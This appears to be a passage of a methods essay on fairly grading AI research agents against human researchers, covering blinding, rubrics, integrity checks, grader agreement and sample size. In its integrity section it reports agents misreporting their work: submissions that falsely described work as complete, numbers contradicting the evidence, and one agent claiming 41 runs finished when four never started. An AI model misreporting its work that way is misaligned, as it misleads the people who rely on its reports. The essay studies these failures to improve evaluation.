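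Bias can also favor the agent. In medicine, assessors who know which treatment a patient received often favor the new one, according to *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*. Graders who helped build an agent, or who hope for a striking result, have a similar reason to grade its work generously.

### Preparing the work

Somebody who won't be grading should prepare the submissions and keep the list of who produced each one. Both sides should use the same template, with set headings and a minimum and maximum length. With only a maximum, an agent may fill the page every time while a busy researcher writes half a page.

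The preparer then names each file with a random code. Labelling the two groups A and B is risky because a grader who works out which group one file belongs to can then identify the rest. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, gives the same warning. The preparer also removes names, acknowledgements, AI-use statements, logs and timestamps. Timestamps can reveal an agent's work, for example by showing that a file was saved every four minutes through the night. In code, the preparer also removes the change history and any comments that mention a model.

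Without the logs, a grader who sees only the paper can't tell whether it matches its code, and mismatches were common in Lee and colleagues' study. A separate auditor can check the full records and tell the graders only whether the paper matches them.

Once the submissions have been lightly edited for language, each grader should receive them in a different random order. If a grader sees every version of one project side by side, several similar AI versions can make the human one stand out. Showing each grader only one version of each project avoids this, but takes more graders to collect the same number of scores. The graders should have had no part in the work and shouldn't know how many submissions came from each side. Asking a few outsiders to guess who wrote some practice submissions may also reveal giveaways that the preparer missed.

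Hiding the source of work from graders sometimes requires limiting what one side can do. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) compared AI with sonographers, the technicians who take ultrasound scans, at measuring how well a heart pumps. A cardiologist then corrected each measurement. The AI could have traced every heartbeat in a video, but the team showed the cardiologists only one traced beat because sonographers usually trace just one. This helped to hide the source, but it meant the trial didn't test whether tracing every beat would have been better.

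### What editing can destroy

Correcting typos removes an obvious sign of human work, but clear writing is often part of what graders assess. If an editor clarifies a muddled paragraph, the researcher gets credit for clarity she didn't achieve. Editing can also change the claims. An editor who turns "this rules out the method" into "this may rule out the method" removes an overclaim that the graders should have penalised.

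Automatic checks can miss such changes. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers in confident and in cautious language, with instructions to leave the science unchanged. Both versions scored at least 0.998 out of 1 against the originals on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, but the cautious versions contained about nine times as many hedges, such as "may" and "appears", as the originals. All six AI graders tended to score the confident versions higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 21.0% of papers above the acceptance threshold only in their confident version, and 2.8% only in their cautious one.

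The safest edit corrects only the spelling and grammar in both sides' work. A specialist who isn't grading should compare each edited text with its original and restore any claim that has changed. If clarity counts towards the score, separate graders can assess it from the unedited texts, so that the people grading the methods see only the edited versions.

### Thirty-two research plans

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, used much of this procedure. For each of eight projects, on subjects from flickering galaxy centers to the debris left by laser cutting, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic supplied a title, a background and a goal, then wrote a one-page plan without AI. Students from outside the topic gave the same three items to mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and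 DeepSeek and kept each model's first answer. This produced eight human plans and 24 AI plans.

Every plan was under 300 words, with the same four headings and no more than five steps, each with an estimated duration. ChatGPT was then told to correct the typos and grammar in the human plans while changing the content as little as possible. Editing only the human plans was a weakness, and so was using ChatGPT, which was one of the competitors and may have shifted those plans towards its own style.

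Four human graders, all faculty members or senior postdocs, guessed who had written each plan and then scored it from 1 to 5 on clarity, methods, resources and feasibility. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 did the same, and Liu and colleagues ran two more AI graders as checks.

| Grader | AI plans identified | Human plans identified | AI plans' mean score | Human plans' mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
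| Four human graders | 79% | 72% | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 4.47 | 3.59 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 4.41 | 3.47 |
| Codex 5.5 Pro, which scored before guessing | 100% | 100% | 4.51 | 3.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 100% | 4.24 | 3.72 |

The individual human graders correctly identified whether a plan came from a human or an AI 59% to 88% of the time. Someone who answered "AI" for every plan would have been correct about 75% of the time, so the least accurate grader did worse than that.

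The human graders said that AI plans looked "too clean", followed a tight five-step structure, cited nothing, set round-number timelines, and listed irrelevant tools or machine-learning buzzwords. They thought citations, the word "we", a modest scope and odd jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs" pointed to a human author. They often disagreed about whether a feature suggested a human or an AI. The two main AI graders named similar cues but applied them without error.

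The four human graders were also co-authors, so they knew what the study was testing and may have known some of the planners. They sometimes took a mention of a particular instrument as a sign that the planner came from a particular institute. Nobody had told the graders the ratio of human to AI plans, but one guessed "AI" after having "already selected two humans", which suggests that this grader expected a certain number of human plans. Outside graders would have had fewer such clues.

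Liu and colleagues reproduce all four plans for one project, on whether certain fields could have driven the rapid expansion of the early universe. In the human plan, the project is an internship with steps that add up to 12 to 16 weeks. The AI plans take 12, 15 and 20 months. Using a template or checking grammar would not hide this difference, and hiding it would be a mistake because the graders had to judge whether each timeline was realistic.

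The near-identical average scores also depend heavily on a few plans. The human graders preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, but one human plan scored only 2.4. Without that plan, the human average would be 3.68 instead of 3.52. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' lead over it. Much of that correlation is arithmetic, because they calculate the lead by subtracting the human score.

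The graders often disagreed and weren't always specialists in the topic, which could have made real differences in quality harder to detect. The study is reasonable evidence that models from 2025 could write a one-page plan that a general panel likes as much as a young expert's, but it provides no evidence about which plans would have worked.

### AI graders' preference for AI work

The two main AI graders rated the AI plans above the human ones in all eight projects. The gap in their scores was 1.1 to 1.2 points on clarity and resources, and 0.6 to 0.8 on methods and feasibility. Neither grader favored its own developer's model. Both gave their highest scores to ChatGPT's plans, which the human graders scored lowest.

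Hiding the author's name won't remove this preference, because the graders were probably responding to something in the plans themselves. Labels made AI graders harsher on AI work in experiments by Haverals and Martin and by Leysen and colleagues, so knowing who wrote the plans should have lowered the AI plans' scores, if it did anything. Codex scored the plans before it had to guess who wrote them and showed the same gap. Sonnet 4.6 failed to recognise a third of the AI plans and still preferred them as a group.

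Liu and colleagues call this a pro-AI bias, which assumes that the human graders were right, but the AI graders could have noticed merits that the humans missed. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found a similar disagreement over whole papers. In 15 pairs where AI graders had scored the AI-written paper much higher than the human one, human checkers preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI paper in 33.3%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues showed that confident wording alone can raise an AI grader's score, so style probably explains at least part of the AI graders' preference.

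A one-point preference for agents' plans can reverse a result. If the researchers' plans were truly half a point better, a grader with that preference would score them half a point worse. A study that compares people with agents shouldn't rely on an AI grader unless its scores agree with blinded experts' scores on both sides' work, because high agreement on the agents' work alone would not reveal the preference.

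### Bang's blinding index

Medical researchers measure how well blinding worked with Bang's blinding index, which Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) explain in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*. It has a separate value for each group:

index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all guesses, including "don't know"

The index is 1 if every guess is right, −1 if every guess is wrong and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance. Researchers often treat values between −0.2 and 0.2 as a sign of good blinding, though some allow up to 0.3. In He and colleagues' trial, cardiologists guessed correctly for 557 of the scans that AI had measured, guessed incorrectly for 427 and were unsure about 756. The index for those scans is (557 − 427) ÷ 1,740, or 0.07. For the scans that sonographers had measured, it was 0.09.

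In the study of research plans, 76 of the human graders' 96 guesses about AI plans were right, so the index is (76 − 20) ÷ 96, or 0.58. For the human plans, 23 of 32 guesses were right, so the index is (23 − 9) ÷ 32, or 0.44. Both are well above the usual cut-offs, so the blinding largely failed, although the graders were wrong about roughly one plan in four.

Each index is hard to interpret without the other. Suppose graders can't tell the plans apart but believe that three quarters come from AI, and guess at random in that proportion. They will correctly label 75% of AI plans and 25% of human ones, which gives indices of 0.5 and −0.5. The 0.58 for AI plans is therefore only slightly higher than such guessing could produce. The 0.44 for human plans is much stronger evidence that graders could tell the plans apart, because such guessing would have made it negative.

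Muñoz Laguna and colleagues warn that Bang's index suits groups of equal size, and this study had three AI plans for every human one. They describe a simpler index that works for unequal groups: the share of AI plans that graders called AI minus the share of human plans they called AI. Here that is 79% − 28%, or 51 percentage points. It would be about zero if graders couldn't tell AI plans from human ones.

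### Why 128 guesses are not 128 pieces of evidence

The graders made 128 guesses about only 32 plans. If a plan contains an obvious giveaway, all four graders may spot it, and their four correct guesses provide little more information than one would. Guesses by the same grader are also related because each grader has habits, and guesses about plans for the same project are related too.

Treating the 32 guesses about human plans as independent gives a 95% interval for the index of roughly 0.13 to 0.75. If guesses about the same plan have a correlation of 0.3, the 32 guesses carry only as much information as 32 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 17, independent ones, and the interval widens to between 0.01 and 0.87. The true correlation could be lower, since the graders read the same cues differently. But at 0.3, even an unlimited number of graders looking at these eight plans would provide only as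 much information as about 27 independent guesses, so a study needs more plans to measure blinding precisely.

### What a right guess means

A grader can identify the author from the quality of the work, which reformatting can't hide. Patients in drug trials can similarly work out which treatment they received from its results. In *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, 26 of the 39 patients on placebo correctly guessed that they were on it and 8 guessed wrong, giving an index of 0.46, almost the same as for the human research plans. Of those 26, 20 said they had guessed placebo at least partly because they hadn't improved.

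*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* doesn't require tests of blinding, partly for this reason. A study of research quality should still ask graders to guess who did the work and explain why. Their reasons show whether they guessed "human" because of quality, such as a realistic timeline, or because of style, such as the word "blobs". Only a guess based on style means that the preparer could have hidden more.

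Graders don't always know why they guessed as they did. *Assessment of blinding to treatment allocation in studies of a cannabis-based medicine* offers another method, listing the likely giveaways and testing whether they affected the results. For research plans, the analyst could check whether AI plans with round-number timelines scored lower on clarity than other AI plans, since the timeline shouldn't affect clarity.

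### When blinding fails

Graders should score all the work before they hear that they will have to guess who did it. Liu and colleagues had their human graders guess first, which could have led them to score each plan on who they thought wrote it instead of on its quality. The Codex check suggests that the order doesn't matter for an AI grader, but no human grader scored first.

The analyst can then compare scores according to what the graders guessed. In He and colleagues' trial, cardiologists changed the AI's measurements by an average of 0.97 percentage points less than the sonographers'. The difference was 1.72 points when they were unsure who had made the measurement and 0.36 points, with a confidence interval that included zero, when they guessed right. If the AI had done well because cardiologists recognised it and deferred to it, its advantage should have been largest when they guessed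 right.

Comparing scores by graders' guesses about authorship can't always show whether the graders are biased. Suppose they give an average of 70 to work they think is human and 60 to work they think is AI, regardless of who did it. They may be penalising AI, or they may be assuming that good work must be human, and both would produce the same averages. To tell these apart, a study can show extra graders the same submissions with randomly assigned labels, as Haverals and Martin did, and explain the deception afterwards. If the labels change the scores, the graders are responding to supposed authorship.

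The best protection is to measure outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion. The study team can check whether the code runs, whether a finding holds in data that neither side has seen, and whether the datasets named in a plan exist. If a project goes ahead, the team can compare the time it takes with the planned timeline. When these outcomes favor the same side as the graders do, it matters less if the graders could tell who did the work.

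### Experts who already know the answer

The people best able to judge a piece of research sometimes can't be blinded, because they did the work themselves. In the companion study, *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026) asked the experts behind the same eight projects to judge references that AI had found. Each expert knew which references they had chosen themselves. The AI references they marked as irrelevant made up 6% to 31% of the combined human and AI lists, depending on the model.

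A physicist from another specialty could hardly have made those judgments, and Hell and colleagues acknowledge that they were subjective. But the design was one-sided, because nobody judged whether the experts' own references were relevant. An expert who called one of the AI's papers relevant also had to admit having missed it. Kirgis and colleagues' graders were in a similar position because they had written the original papers.

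It is worth using an unblinded grader with deep knowledge when that knowledge uncovers errors that others can confirm, such as an equation that wrongly assumes a flat universe. A grader's preference can influence overall scores much more easily, so those should come from blinded graders.

A study can use both the project's owner and blinded specialists as graders. Before either side starts work, the owner writes down what a good answer must contain. She later reads both sides' submissions and lists specific errors. The specialists decide which of those errors are real and how serious they are, then score the work. If her criticisms of the agent's work hold up less often than her criticisms of the researchers' work, that is evidence that knowing who wrote each submission affected her judgment.

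## Grading quality on several dimensions

An overall score can hide what each side does well. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers in the ResearchArena test. AI reviewers with access to the code and logs gave the two best agents almost the same average score, about 4.6 out of 10 for Claude Code and 4.5 for Codex. But Claude Code scored higher for novelty and significance, while Codex scored higher for reproducibility and for reporting results that matched its files. A laboratory looking for new ideas should therefore prefer Claude Code, and one looking for results to build on should prefer Codex.

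### A rubric with described levels

Graders need to score each dimension separately. They also need a description of what each score means, because two graders may otherwise rate the same work "good" and "fair". The rubric below would suit most computational research. Graders give a 2 or a 4 to work that falls between two descriptions.

| Dimension | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A central result is wrong | The central results are right, but some minor ones are wrong | Every result that the graders checked is right |
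| Soundness of method | The experiment can't answer the question | It can, but another plausible explanation remains | It rules out the main alternative explanations |
| Originality | Repeats published work | Applies a known method to a new case | Offers a method or finding that is new to specialists |
| Importance | Specialists would have no use for it | People working on the same narrow problem would use it | It would change what others in the field work on |
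| Clarity | A specialist can't tell what was done | A specialist can follow it with help from the code | A specialist can follow it on first reading |
| Reproducibility | Essential code or data are missing | The code runs after repairs | An outsider gets the same results without help |

Correctness and soundness need separate scores because a paper can report the right average from an experiment that doesn't support its conclusion. Originality and importance also need separate scores because an original method can solve an unimportant problem.

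Different people can score different dimensions. For example, a programmer can rerun the code while a specialist judges importance. Each grader should note the evidence for a score, such as the file that contradicts a table, so that someone else can check the score. Scoring all the submissions on one dimension before starting the next also helps, because a grader who has just admired a paper's method may be generous about its clarity.

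### How weights can change the winner

Suppose an agent and a researcher receive these scores.

| Dimension | Agent | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4 | 4 |
| Soundness of method | 3 | 4 |
| Originality | 2 | 4 |
| Importance | 2 | 4 |
| Clarity | 5 | 2 |
| Reproducibility | 5 | 2 |

With equal weights, the agent wins by 3.5 to 3.3. If originality and importance count double, the researcher wins by 3.5 to 3.1. Neither set of weights is wrong, but a designer who chooses between them after seeing the scores can decide which side wins.

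This can happen with real grades too. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write research proposals using only literature published by the end of 2025. Eleven reviewers scored 96 of the proposals and 96 papers from 2026 in the same fields, without being told which were which. They saw the title, abstract and a structured summary of each document, and each document received two reviews. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

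| Dimension | 2026 papers | Proposals, all six models | Proposals, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 51.0 |
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 63.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 61.7 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 | 46.9 |

The proposals as a group scored lower than the papers on all five dimensions, so no choice of weights could put them ahead. For DeepSeek's proposals, the result depends on the weights. They lead the papers by 63.7 to 62.5 if all five dimensions count equally, but trail by 63.8 to 64.2 if feasibility and expected success make up half of the total. Neither lead means much with only 16 DeepSeek proposals in the sample, but a single weighted score would still have shown one group ahead.

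The reviewers also guessed who had written each document. They labelled the proposals as AI-generated in 86% of reviews, compared with 39% for the papers. This is by far the largest difference in the results, but it measures how recognisable the proposals were rather than their quality.

The comparison probably exaggerates the human lead in feasibility and expected success. Researchers had already carried out the work in the papers, and the abstracts usually show that the method worked, whereas the proposals contain only predictions. Most of the models were also small or cheap. Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, scored far below the rest. Without it, the proposals would have scored slightly higher than the papers on presentation (63.8 to 62.5) but still 17 points lower on expected success.

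The study's designers should set the weight of each dimension before anyone submits work, preferably by asking the people who would use the research. They should publish the score for every dimension and recalculate the total with other reasonable weights. If the winner changes, they should report that the better side depends on what the reader values.

### Ideas that look original until someone tries them

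Scores for originality can also depend on whether graders give them before or after the ideas are carried out. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing to write ideas and to review human and AI ideas blind. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel but less feasible, according to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026). In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, experts carried out both human and AI ideas, and the AI ideas' apparent advantage in novelty largely disappeared, according to Lee and colleagues.

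One likely reason is vagueness. Drawing on the 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues told their agents that the main weakness of AI ideas is vague implementation details. A reader can imagine an exciting version of a vague idea, but whoever carries it out has to choose a specific version, which may be ordinary.

The reviewers in *IdeaTaste* rated the AI proposals lower for contribution. This may not contradict the 2024 result, because contribution is broader than novelty and the two studies used different kinds of human work. Si and colleagues' participants wrote ideas for the study, while the papers in *IdeaTaste* described projects that researchers had thought worth finishing and releasing. A study can therefore use proposals alone to compare how promising the two sides' ideas look, but it needs to carry out at least some of the ideas before claiming that one side does more original research.

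### Reading the paper and inspecting the work

ResearchArena shows how much graders can miss if they see only the manuscript. Three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 topics. An automated reviewer developed at Stanford read only the manuscripts, and the same agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code, logs and results. Both kinds of review used a 0-to-10 scale. Zhang and colleagues also inspected all the papers and their files themselves.

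| Agent | Score from manuscript | Score with files | Papers that didn't match their files | Papers with too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% |

An automated reviewer given only the manuscripts rated Claude Code's papers as highly as a typical human submission to the ICLR conference, which it scored at 5.42. Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09 once reviewers could see the files. Zhang and colleagues also inspected the papers themselves and concluded that none of the 117 met the standard for acceptance at a leading conference.

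Different reviewers scored the papers with the files, and they may have been stricter, so the fall in scores can't be attributed to the files alone. A cleaner test would have the same reviewers score each paper before and after opening the files. The human papers were not scored with files, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen. The mismatches are firmer evidence, because checking a number against the results file requires little judgment. However, they describe models from early 2026, and newer ones may report their work more accurately.

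The manuscript reviewer was also poor at telling good human papers from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues read its reviews of 200 ICLR submissions and judged that it would have accepted 76% of the papers the conference accepted and 52% of those the conference rejected. Its average scores for the two groups differed by only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for the human reviewers. This comparison favors the human reviewers, because their scores helped decide which papers got in. Even so, a grader that would accept about half of the rejected papers can't establish that an agent's work is good enough to publish.

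In a head-to-head study, the agents and the human researchers should both submit their code, data and logs. The study's software should save versions automatically for both, because a researcher who overwrites old results as she works could look dishonest next to an agent whose every command is recorded.

### When a failed integrity check should override the rest

A weighted average lets good writing make up for a false result. Suppose an agent's paper scores 5 on everything except correctness, where it scores 1 because the agent invented its main finding. Its average is 4.3, higher than that of a researcher's honest paper that scores 4 throughout. No sensible reader would prefer the agent's paper, and giving correctness a larger weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

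Lee and colleagues avoided this by making integrity a condition of passing, however good the science was. Of the 21 submissions that met this condition, 11 came from GPT-6-Astra, 6 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 from Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents had none. In 85 of the 135 submissions, reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 submissions falsely described work as complete.

Those figures count a submission as passing only if it passed every integrity check. If passing 90% of the checks had been enough, Opus 5.5 would have passed on 9 of its 15 submissions instead of 4. The six agents with no passing submissions would still have had none, so the strict rule does not explain their failure.

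An agent can break such a rule without inventing anything. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to run four kinds of test at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but the program took its list of runs from the faulty schedule. It reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from these submissions by hand and found 53 that lacked support. Of those, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. In one case, the agent had presented a standard deviation from another experiment as its method's error. The other six had no source in the files, though some may have been calculated and never saved. Simply searching the files for each number would therefore miss most of these errors.

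Misplaced numbers can still ruin a paper, but people make this mistake too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an earlier automated check of psychology papers that found at least one inconsistent statistic in about half of them. Many human papers would presumably fail a rule that allowed no errors. Applying that rule to agents while trusting researchers' numbers would make the comparison invalid.

A better rule is to check whether the paper's main conclusion still holds once the error is corrected. If it doesn't, or if either side deliberately invented evidence, the submission should fail whatever its other scores. If it does, graders should lower the correctness score and continue grading. One agent's paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320. That error would be minor in most papers but would be enough to fail a study of how long to train.

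Failed submissions should stay in the results. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts, of which six use real findings and average 70 out of 100, while four rely on invented findings. Human researchers average 60 with no failures. If the analyst drops the four bad attempts, the agent leads by 70 to 60, but scoring them as zero lowers its average to 42. Zero is the fairer score if a laboratory would have to throw the work away, but the study should report the failure rate separately, since some laboratories could easily catch the failures and run the agent again.

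### Measuring agreement between graders

If two graders often disagree, the result may depend on who did the grading. The simplest measure of their agreement is percent agreement, the share of cases in which they reach the same decision. This can be misleading when one decision is much more common. For example, two graders who each reject 90% of papers at random will agree 82% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then:

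κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI grader check the integrity of 30 of the submissions from Lee and colleagues' study. The original grader passed 6 and the second passed 12. They both passed 5 and both failed 17, so they agreed on 22 of the 30, or 73%. By chance they would have agreed on 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 56%. Kappa adjusts for this, and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.73 − 0.56) ÷ 0.44, or about 0.39, so the agreement is much weaker than 73% makes it seem.

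The same calculation gives a similar result for the two NeurIPS committees. Their verdicts are consistent with each committee accepting 50 of 200 papers, with 25 accepted by both. Such committees would agree on 75% of decisions, compared with 62.5% if they drew lots, so kappa is about 0.33. Experienced reviewers who had the whole paper did better than chance, but not by enough for a study to rely on one committee's verdict.

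Kappa in this form treats a one-point disagreement the same as a four-point one, so it suits yes-or-no decisions better than scores. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of the disagreement into account. It also works with more than two graders and when some scores are missing, which is useful if each grader sees only part of the work. It is defined as:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

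Suppose two graders give four reports scores of 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 5. They give the same score to only one report, so their exact agreement is 25%. But the average squared difference between their scores for the same report is 0.75, while the average for any two of the eight scores is 5.11. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.75 ÷ 5.11, or 0.85, which reflects that the graders largely agree on which reports are better and by how much.

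The intraclass correlation, another measure for scores, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the reports rather than between the graders. Its simplest version gives 0.87 here. If one grader always scores a point lower than another, some versions count that constant difference as disagreement and others ignore it. Ignoring it is reasonable if every grader scores both sides' work equally often, since a harsh grader then lowers both averages by the same amount. If one grader saw mostly agents' reports, the difference in harshness could decide the result.

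Studies should report agreement between graders separately for each dimension, because graders who agree about reproducibility may disagree about importance. Even graders who agree closely can be wrong, since they may share a mistaken belief or all be impressed by the same confident style.

### Does discussion find the truth?

Letting graders discuss their scores can raise agreement. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by a model. Four researchers scored each proposal on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also said how confident they were. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences between proposals with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

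The headline rise in agreement, from 53% to 68%, compares all preferences before discussion with only those that researchers held with strong confidence afterwards. Guessing would give about 50%. The full figures are less encouraging about the effect of discussion.

| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
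| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement. Keeping only confident preferences raised agreement by 6 points before discussion and by 19 points afterwards. The gain from discussion among confident preferences is based on 76 comparisons before and 65 after, so it could easily be due to chance.

Discussion can make graders agree because one notices a mistake or because one gives in. Comparing each researcher with the other pair was a good way to distinguish the two, because people who merely adopt each other's opinions will agree more with each other but no more with outsiders. The comparison can't rule out opinions that the whole group shares, though, and all ten researchers came from two organisations in the same field.

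The recorded discussions suggest when talking is likely to help. Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work. A colleague can quickly correct both. Another 23% came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, practicality and novelty. Graders who converge on those questions after a short conversation may just be giving in. The researchers had only about six minutes to read and score each proposal before the discussion, so more reading time might have prevented some misreadings.

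Checking scores against written rules can achieve some of the same gains without persuasion. When two people labelled 48 numbers for Alfaqeeh and colleagues, kappa was 0.75. A review then found that four of the first person's labels broke the written rules, and correcting them raised kappa to 0.89. The second person had independently chosen the corrected label in all four cases.

A head-to-head study should save every grader's original scores and use those to measure agreement. Graders can then discuss factual points, such as whether an experiment had a control group, and record which fact made them change a score. Disagreements about importance should stay in the data. To test whether discussion made the scores more accurate, the study needs a measure independent of the graders' opinions, such as whether a finding replicates.

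Filtering scores by graders' confidence is riskier in a head-to-head study than in *TASTE*, which needed only a set of clear cases. Baig and colleagues also required the proposals' scores to differ by at least two points, which helped raise estimated human agreement to 77% on the final 92 pairs. A study comparing agents with human researchers can't discard pairs with similar scores. If graders are unsure about muddled reports, dropping their unsure scores would help whichever side wrote more of those reports. The main analysis should include every score, with the confident ones reported separately.

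### When AI graders can help

AI graders are most useful for specific questions with checkable answers, such as whether a cited paper exists or a table matches the logs. They can answer thousands of these questions, which few experts would agree to do.

Lee and colleagues checked their grader by asking the scientists behind the original papers to review some of the agents' work. The grader matched all 41 of the scientists' judgments about whether a submission had met its goal. The rubric covered 94% of the major weaknesses the scientists raised, and the grader matched their judgment on 83% of those. For comments on scientific quality and impact, coverage fell to 75% and agreement to 64%.

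One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had led to the new method. The AI grader gave the same paper high marks for engaging with the literature, because it included all the comparisons. The difference between comparing a method with earlier work and explaining how that work led to it is hard to turn into a checklist, and it is close to what people mean by good research.

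The test also started mainly from the scientists' criticisms, so it shows whether the grader noticed real faults but provides little evidence of how often it flagged faults that weren't there. A grader that gave everything a failing grade would have done well. Validation needs both work that experts consider good and work they consider bad.

Overall judgments of research ideas are even harder. On the final pairs in *TASTE*, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points, but on only 18 pairs.

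The choice of AI grader can change a study's result as much as the choice of agent. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' experiment, a second grader passed twice as many submissions as the original grader, using the same rubric. Both graders ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and those with open weights) in the same order, so the ranking was more dependable than the pass rate. But none of the submissions came from a person, and AI graders may prefer AI work, so this agreement is only partly reassuring for a comparison with people.

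Running the same grader again is a weak check, partly because the grader can repeat the same mistake each time. In tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-6-Astra gave the same overall grade in all four attempts for 86.5% of submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual questions, but when a submission must pass every check, a single changed answer can change the overall grade from pass to fail.

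The designer can check an AI grader by having blinded experts score a random sample of both sides' work without seeing the AI's scores. The designer then compares the two sets of scores on each dimension and counts both the sound work the AI failed and the flawed work it passed. If the AI wrongly fails 5% of the agents' sound reports and 20% of the researchers', it gives the agents a 15-percentage-point advantage on sound reports, even though it grades most of them correctly. The designer can then rewrite the rubric and test it on a new sample, or have people grade that dimension.

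An AI grader that passes can do the routine checks on every submission and send anything suspicious to a person. It should not treat a number as false just because it can't find the source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program to trace numbers to the files behind them, and when it certified a number, people agreed 92% of the time. But more than half of the numbers it could not certify were also traceable, so counting them all as fabricated would have been wrong in most cases.

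## What a small study can and cannot show

A study can include hundreds of runs and thousands of grades and still provide very little evidence about how agents compare with researchers on a kind of work. Suppose an agent attempts one task 100 times and beats the researcher's result in 90 of those attempts. That shows fairly precisely how the agent does on this task, but another task might suit the researcher better. The sample size for the broader comparison is the number of tasks, which in this study is one.

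### What counts as one observation

Treating related measurements as independent is a mistake biologists call pseudo-replication. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* (Reynolds, 2026) describes an experiment in which four mice in one cage receive drug A and four mice in another receive drug B. The sample size is two, not eight, because the experimenter assigned the drugs to cages, and anything odd about one cage affects all four mice in it. Similarly, taking three tissue samples from each of six mice gives a sample size of six, not 18.

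A study that collects many grades of one report still has a sample of only one report. Ten graders can show that specialists think well of that report, but the agent's next report may be much worse.

Pseudo-replication is common even among people trained to avoid it. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed experiments that treated parent animals and measured effects in their offspring. Only 22% clearly used the right unit, 46% had pseudo-replication, and the rest gave too little information to judge.

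Treating related questions as independent can make results look far more precise than they are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance).

### How much eight tasks can show

A formula shows what a study gains from more tasks, more researchers or more runs. For each task, take the logarithm of the researchers' time minus the logarithm of the agent's time, then average these differences over all the tasks. As with TasteVal's geometric means, a twofold lead on one task then cancels a twofold lag on another. With T tasks, h researchers per task and r runs per task, the variance of the average difference is:

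σ²_task ÷ T + σ²_human ÷ (T × h) + σ²_agent ÷ (T × r)

The task variance measures how much the agent's true speed advantage changes from one task to another. The human variance measures how much researchers differ on the same task, and the agent variance measures how much the agent's runs differ on the same task.

Suppose the standard deviations are 0.6 for tasks, 0.5 for researchers and 0.4 for runs, and the study has 8 tasks, 2 researchers per task and 6 runs per task. Then:

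0.36 ÷ 8 + 0.25 ÷ 16 + 0.16 ÷ 48 = 0.045 + 0.016 + 0.003 = 0.064

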